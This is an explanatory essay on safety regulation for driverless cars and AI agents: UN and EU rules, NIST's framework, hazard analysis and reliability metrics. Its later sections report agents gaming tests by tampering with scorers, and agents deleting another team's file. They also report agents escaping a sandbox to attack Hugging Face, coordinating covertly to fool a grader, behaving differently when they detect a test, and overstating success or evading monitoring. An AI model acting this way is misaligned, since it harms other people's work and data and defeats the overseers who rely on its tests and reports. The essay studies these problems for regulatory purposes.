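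Regulators also have to choose whose harm counts. The campaign group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the UN definition of other road users. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the drafting group agreed to consider the question further. The draft already lists animal behaviour among the things an ADS may encounter, so the dispute is partly about whether to protect animals for their own sake or treat them only as obstacles to avoid.

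Suppliers worry more about cost. CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, welcomes common rules in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), but warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs and create bottlenecks. Small firms could suffer most, because much of the cost of a safety case does not depend on the number of vehicles. A hypothetical $3 million safety case would add $30,000 per vehicle to a fleet of 100 shuttles, but $1,000 per vehicle to a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis.

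Regulators could help by letting a supplier get an ADS approved separately and sell it to several vehicle manufacturers, who would not have to repeat the whole assessment. British officials have been considering this for Regulation 185. They also list difficulties, including unclear legal responsibility and the risk that a supplier will withhold information from the vehicle manufacturer. An ADS that is safe in one vehicle may be unsafe in another with longer stopping distances, so somebody would still have to test each combination of ADS and vehicle.

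The FIA, which represents motoring clubs around the world, supports the UN rules. But in its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), advocacy director Stefano Ammirati says that they should not be considered a "definitive validation of this technology" and that regulators should monitor how the vehicles perform in practice. He also argues that a person should not become responsible while the ADS is driving. If responsibility can pass back to the user at a difficult moment, a manufacturer has less reason to make the car handle that moment well.

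### Regulating through simulation

Some legal scholars would make simulation the main way to regulate mobile robots, including cars, ships and drones. They argue that detailed design rules cannot keep up with fast-changing software, and that a fixed performance test covers too few situations. A robot has many interacting parts, a tiny change in the input to a machine-learning component can drastically change its output, and the robot's surroundings vary endlessly. Teslas, for example, have mistaken the moon for a yellow traffic light. In their view, unexpected behaviour emerges from the combination of these factors, and a regulator can find enough of it only by running the robot through hundreds of thousands of simulated situations, including highly unusual ones.

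The same scholars doubt that rules about a company's processes are enough for safety-critical robots, because a flaw in shared software could cause many accidents before monitoring and recalls stopped them. This is a good argument for demanding strong evidence before release, but a weaker one for simulation, because a simulator built by the same company may contain the same mistaken assumptions as its cars. Even 300,000 simulated runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car fails in fewer than one in 100,000 of the situations the simulator generates.

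The proposal also covers only one robot operating on its own, and excludes mixed traffic and larger transport systems. A regulator who followed it exactly could simulate a dark junction thousands of times without discovering the queue for remote assistance. To simulate the whole fleet, the regulator would need the company's figures on staffing and requests for help.

Simulating cameras and lidar is harder than simulating the decisions a car makes once it knows what is around it, yet many dangerous mistakes begin with perception. No international regulator has the budget to build its own platform to simulate both, so authorities would depend heavily on manufacturers' simulators. Carmakers have gamed complicated tests before, including those for European exhaust emissions. An authority could make gaming harder by writing some scenarios itself and keeping them secret until the test.

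## Do rules for AI models and software agents have the same gap?

Most AI systems do work other than driving, such as screening job applicants, flagging patients for a doctor or, as software agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer. The two best-known sets of rules for them, the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary American framework, both call for more than accuracy and good test scores. But most of the figures companies can produce under them measure reliability.

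### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. It leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lives. The company must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article gives no figures for these levels, although it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

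Most of Article 15 concerns reliability, but parts of it go further. Companies must make their systems resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, companies must also limit feedback loops in which it learns from its own biased outputs.

Article 9 goes beyond reliability more clearly. It requires a risk management system in which the company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether or not anything has failed. These include risks from foreseeable misuse. The company must update this analysis throughout the AI system's life, using monitoring data.

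However, Article 9 covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A risk that comes mainly from how a hospital or police force is run could fall outside it. The Act partly fills this gap by requiring public bodies and some private ones to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems.

Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the company sets in advance. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the company then judges its own compliance. A test score is much easier to produce and check than a thorough search for hazards, so companies may well put most of their effort into the scores.

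It will be some time before anyone can tell whether the EU's rules for AI have the same gap, because most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce "systemic risks".

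### NIST's framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, starting with "valid and reliable". A valid system meets the needs of its intended use, and NIST's definition of reliability is nearly the same as the engineering definition. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other six characteristics.

NIST treats safety and reliability as separate characteristics. It defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. But it expects safety metrics to reflect reliability, robustness, monitoring and how quickly people respond to failures. An organisation that collected only these metrics could miss harm from a system that was working as specified.

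The rest of the framework should make that less likely. NIST advises organisations to work out who will use a system and whom it could affect, and warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those in real use. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe's main example is predictive policing, in which software forecasts crime and police use the forecasts to decide where to go. Developers have tried to make such software fair by correcting bias in the model's outputs. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, they will make more arrests there, and developers may use those arrests to train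 the next version.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, and each patrol records one offence a week wherever it goes. Out of habit, the police send 60 patrols to the first neighbourhood and 40 to the second, so they record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records predicts the same split. The police divide their patrols accordingly, and the next week's records match the prediction exactly. The model would score perfectly on an accuracy test, although crime is actually split equally between the two neighbourhoods.

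Dobbe would extend the hazard analysis to cover where the data come from and how the predictions are used. Analysts would then have to ask why the records differ between neighbourhoods. The AI Act's provision on feedback loops is aimed at this kind of problem. However, the Act's list of high-risk police uses mostly concerns assessments of individuals, so it may not cover software that ranks neighbourhoods.

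Dobbe also cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of a risk classification system. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the system included no model of what a wrong accusation would do to a family, and no safeguards against it. An error rate would not have revealed this, because it counts every wrong accusation the same, whether the family can easily appeal or loses its house.

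These are good explanations of harm that had already happened. They don't show that analysts would have predicted it.

### Hazard analysis for AI products

Researchers have begun to apply STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to AI before harm occurs. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, used it on three products:

- a Dutch tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies
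- a Canadian program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes
- image generators that artists use for storyboards

For each product, they drew three control diagrams that covered its development as well as its use.

One hazard was that the sepsis tool, which is meant to advise doctors, would effectively be in control if a hospital required them to act on every alarm. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 babies have sepsis and that the tool is right 90% of the time, for sick and healthy babies alike. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Doctors who are free to use their judgement can dismiss some of the false alarms. Under the hospital's rule, all 98 healthy babies with false alarms would have tests they don't need, although the tool is equally accurate in both cases.

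Rismani and colleagues also found missing feedback between the people who collect data and those who later build models with it. Another hazard arises when retraining or an update gives a system new abilities that its safeguards were not designed for. Rismani and colleagues argue that methods that examine datasets, models and users separately tend to miss such problems. But nobody analysed the same products with another method, so the study doesn't show that other analysts would have missed these hazards. Several of the hazards were already well known, such as models whose decisions people can't interpret.

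Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, together with the people and software supervising it. Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, but started from an existing list of threats and did not run a blind comparison. At the time, leading AI companies' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way of finding hazards.

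The best practical evidence Mylius cites comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the engineers were looking for threats to a service's reliability, which are easier to agree on than harm to society.

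### Reliability measures for agents

Other researchers want better measures of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that most tests of AI agents report only the average success rate. They propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. One of the consistency measures is

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

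where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Consider two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. The first always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of success at every task, so over many attempts it scores only 0.04. A company can learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but can't do this with the second.

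Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Recent models broke fewer rules and predicted their own success more accurately on average. Most performed well despite simulated technical faults, but many still did worse with reworded instructions. The study used only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 tasks, and developers have since released stronger models.

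Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent capable enough never to make mistakes would also be reliable, but they say current agents are far from that point. They also want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

They keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score has a similar weakness:

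safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent scores 0.99 whether it commits minor violations in 4% of tasks or serious violations in 1%. Deleting one customer's records and deleting a whole company's could both have a severity of 1. Rabanser and colleagues warn that high scores don't guarantee safety, since an agent can be consistent and robust while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share.

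Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define failure more broadly, to include unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and even correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. They count an agent as successful if it stops and asks for help because it lacks information. In their example of a failure, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The system has failed even though no single part seems to have.

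This definition brings reliability much closer to safety, provided somebody has listed the unacceptable actions. Pan and colleagues also require a stated set of operating conditions and evidence for the exact version in use. A company that changes the model, its instructions or its tools has to repeat the affected tests.

### What a cheating rate shows

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models, which show the uses and limits of a single rate. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was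 still using.

The last column of the table shows the chance of at least one instance of cheating in 20 similar tasks, if the tasks are independent:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

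The results are good evidence that the models at the top and bottom of the table behave very differently on these tasks. Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be mostly chance.

An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A rate of 4% could mean that an agent cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. A company whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid an agent of the second kind, while most others could use it safely. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help buyers tell these cases apart.

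The rate of cheating doesn't measure how much damage each instance does. Suppose one agent cheats in 5% of tasks and causes $10 of damage each time, while another cheats in 0.8% and causes $1,000 each time. Over 1,000 tasks, the first does $500 of damage and the second does $8,000. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

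The cheating rate also may not carry over to other settings. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of security tasks, found that changing the instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. A published rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions and tools, and a company that changes either may get a different rate. A good result on one hazard may not extend to another. Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, but they cheated more than OpenAI's models.

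Even a low rate can produce a lot of cheating. If an agent did a million tasks a day like those in the tests, a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 instances a day. Gray Swan, which holds public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards, reports that 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, or 2.8%.

A rate measured by testing agents separately also leaves out what they do together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, posted over 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test.

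Using one agent to check another may help less than it seems. Suppose a worker agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks and a checker misses 10% of cheating. If these errors are independent, cheating goes undetected in 0.08% of tasks. But if the checker misses all of the worker's cheating because it accepts the same excuses, the figure stays at 0.8%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often this happens.

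All these calculations assume that testers can recognise cheating. Testers usually rely on human readers or another AI model, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that both can be unreliable. AISI treats its own rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST similarly presents its counts as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

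### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A driverless car does one job, and its maker can describe the roads and weather in which it should work. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then edit a hospital's database, and there is no agreed equivalent of this operational design domain for it. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with image generators. "Use of the platform" was too vague a boundary for their analysis, so they analysed the production of a particular storyboard instead.

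Companies can limit what an agent may do. An agent that can only look up bookings and issue refunds of up to $200 has something like an operational design domain, and analysts can examine each of its few commands. The AI Act's requirements similarly depend on a system's intended purpose. This approach works less well for agents that people buy for their ability to do almost anything.

Usage is also harder to measure. Crash rates are per mile driven, but an agent's task may take five minutes or eight hours. If one agent does five-minute tasks and another does eight-hour tasks, and each causes harm once in 1,000 tasks, the first causes harm 96 times as often per hour of work. There is no good human benchmark either, because nobody knows how often office workers cut corners on comparable tasks.

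Harm from AI is often hard to count as well. A crash leaves damage and usually a report, but a wrongly rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved. People also disagree about what counts as harm. Rismani and colleagues included loss of creativity and diversity, which injury statistics don't cover, among the possible harms of image generators.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 121 of them severe. The reports are unverified and, like crash counts without mileage, don't give a rate.

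The most troublesome difference is that an agent may behave differently when tested. Carmakers have programmed vehicles to do this in emissions tests, but a language model can sometimes recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to. If an agent cheats in 1.6% of tasks, but recognises half of its tests and never cheats in those, its measured rate will be 0.8%. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in this figure without correcting it.

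Records of real work avoid much of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. These figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the definitions and models differ. The sessions also came from a public dataset and the researchers' own use of agents, so they may not represent other users. AI companies hold far larger records, but a regulator using them would have to protect the private conversations and code they contain.
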